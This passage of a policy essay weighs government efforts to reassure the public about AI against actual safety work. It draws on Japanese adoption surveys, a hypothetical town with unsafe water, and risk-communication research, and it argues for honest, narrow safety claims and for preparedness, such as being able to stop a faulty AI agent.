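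Suppose a hospital has an AI that reads scans more accurately than the available doctors, but patients won't accept its readings unless a doctor also signs them. Even if the signature didn't improve accuracy, it would be worth requiring if it led enough patients to accept the better readings. But the hospital would need good evidence that the AI is more accurate and that the doctors don't wrongly overrule it. It should also be honest with patients about how much checking the doctor does.

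In the town with dangerous water, people who feel safe don't buy home filters, which strengthens the case for treating the supply. If a filter removes 90% of the danger, treating the supply completely would prevent ten times as many cancers among residents who don't use a filter as among the same number who do.

People may also drop precautions when they hear that something has become safer. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point out that people handle a kitchen knife differently if they think it is very sharp, and drive differently on roads they consider difficult. A regulator who makes something safer may therefore prevent fewer injuries than expected. In Happyville, the director has to publicise the treatment because it is useless unless people return to tap water. A director who had only partly cleaned a dangerous supply should be more careful about announcing it, since residents might stop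 using their filters.

### Does unease keep people from useful AI?

Happyville's residents buy bottled water because they are afraid, but the Japanese government's own figures suggest that anxiety, which the government treats as an obstacle to using AI, is not the main one. In a 2024 survey for the communications ministry, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The Cabinet Office slides also show that the most common reasons Japanese people gave for not using it were having no need for it (40.4%) and not knowing how to use it (38.6%). No other reason reached 20%, and worries about leaks, security or safety appear to have been a reason for only about 4%.

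The reasons people give for not using AI can be misleading. Someone who distrusts AI may never look for a use for it and then answer that they don't need it. Some people who had tried it may also have used it less than they wanted to because they worried about their data. But if the answers are roughly right, removing every worry about leaks and safety would bring in few new users. Teaching people how to use AI, or building services they want, should bring in more.

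Use of AI in Japan has also grown quickly. In the ministry's surveys, it roughly tripled in a year, from 9.1% in 2023. Microsoft, using a different method, estimated that 22.5% of the population used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States and 16.4% in China. Japan's growth rate was the third highest in the comparison. According to the slides, the new uses came from large improvements in how well models handle Japanese, which suggests that usefulness brought in more people than reassurance did.

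The government's diagnosis of "insufficient understanding" also doesn't show that people worry too much, because someone who understands AI's risks poorly may underestimate them. Even where unease does keep people from using AI, getting them to use it reduces harm only if it is safer than their alternatives. The same is true of Britain's attempt to speed up adoption through AI assurance.

### How much weight public judgement deserves

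Democratic governments have a reason to listen to uneasy citizens even if the unease does little harm and doesn't stop anyone from using AI. People are entitled to a say in which risks they live with, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement.

Scholars disagree about what to do when the public is mistaken. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free from bias. Even then, he would let regulators override a choice that would make people worse off. Happyville's residents have received the right information but don't believe it, so it isn't clear that their choices meet his conditions.

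Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* argues the opposite, that an honest analysis of costs and benefits has to use what consumers think, not what a regulator believes they should think. Governments don't overturn election results because voters are biased, and the article argues that they shouldn't overrule consumers for that reason either.

The comparison with elections is only partly convincing. Voters can decide to spend public money on the water, and officials should respect that decision. But a vote can't make the water poisonous, and the director shouldn't record cancers as prevented when there were none to prevent. Happyville is also an unusually easy case for democracy because everyone agrees and is willing to pay. Most decisions about AI affect people other than those making them. An employer's confidence in hiring software doesn't protect the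 applicants it wrongly rejects.

Respect for public judgement is also a reason to address people's concerns rather than aim to reassure them. If people are uneasy because they want stricter laws, a government can respect their judgement by passing those laws or explaining why it disagrees. Aiming to reduce their unease treats their judgement as an obstacle. The Japanese draft of the first plan uses the word *fusshoku* for "dispel", which literally means wiping away. A government respects people's judgement when it changes their minds with accurate information, but bypasses it when it relies on friendly mascots or celebrity endorsements.

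### What reassurance can cost

Reassurance can take money and time away from safety. Japan's prefectures spent years testing cattle too young for the tests to protect anyone. An AI institute could similarly spend its time on reassuring demonstrations and leave important models untested. In Happyville, the director might save lives by spending the $600,000 for treatment on a dangerous road junction instead.

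But ignoring people's feelings can cause problems too. *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations* describes the American plan to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The project's supporters disregarded the feelings of the people it would affect, which led to a stalemate in which public distrust outweighed experts' assurances. Listening to residents from the start might have been worth the money, even if it had made the site no safer.

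Reassurance can also weaken the pressure to make AI safer. Japan's government gave public anxiety as one of its two reasons for passing the country's AI law. If officials had calmed people first, they would have had one fewer reason to legislate. Customers who feel safe are also less likely to ask a developer what it has tested.

One reply is that anxious people often demand the wrong fix. Happyville's residents want their harmless water treated, and their demands could distract the director from a real hazard. But this is a reason to help people worry about the right things. Making them worry less about everything would reduce useful pressure as well as misguided pressure.

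The most lasting harm may come when a reassurance proves false. Suppose a government declares ten AI systems safe, and each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The public may then doubt the other statements too, including any that could have led people to switch to something safer. Japan's nuclear industry lost trust in this way after promising that serious accidents couldn't happen.

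Officials can reduce this danger by publishing narrower statements about what they tested, how often the system failed, what they don't know and what users should do if something goes wrong. A later accident would not necessarily contradict such statements. They would probably calm people less than a promise of safety, but people would have better reason to believe them.

How officials behave can also affect people's fear. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) had people read invented news stories about a risk. In two experiments, readers judged the risk greater when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. An agency that answers questions openly may therefore avoid some unnecessary alarm with little effort. But a polite agency can be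 wrong about the danger, so the public still needs evidence of how large the risk is.

### Peace of mind that keeps people prepared

A better reply to these objections is the 2003 panel's ideal of peace of mind, in which people understand safety well and stay prepared. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their files might keep separate backups, block it from making payments and know how to shut it down. They would then have good reason to feel calmer, because a mistake would do less damage.

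Reassurance of this kind avoids many of the drawbacks. Money spent on preparation reduces harm, and people who know which risks remain can still press developers to reduce them. People would not feel betrayed by an accident, because nobody had promised there would be none. Parts of Japan's second plan fit this approach, including public advice for people harmed by AI, better complaint handling, and education about how to use AI.

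Preparation has limits, though. A job applicant can't guard against unfair hiring software by making backups, and a household can do little about a cyberattack on its electricity supplier. Developers might also blame unprepared users for problems caused by a fault in the system. Governments would still have to test systems and require repairs, particularly where the people at risk can't protect themselves.

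Preparation may also make people more anxious at first. The Japanese officials who advised against a nuclear evacuation drill were probably right that it could worry residents, but the residents needed the practice. A government that wants people to be prepared should therefore measure what they can do as well as how they feel. It could give users of AI agents a realistic exercise and count how many can stop an agent that is deleting their files, recover what they lost and report the fault.
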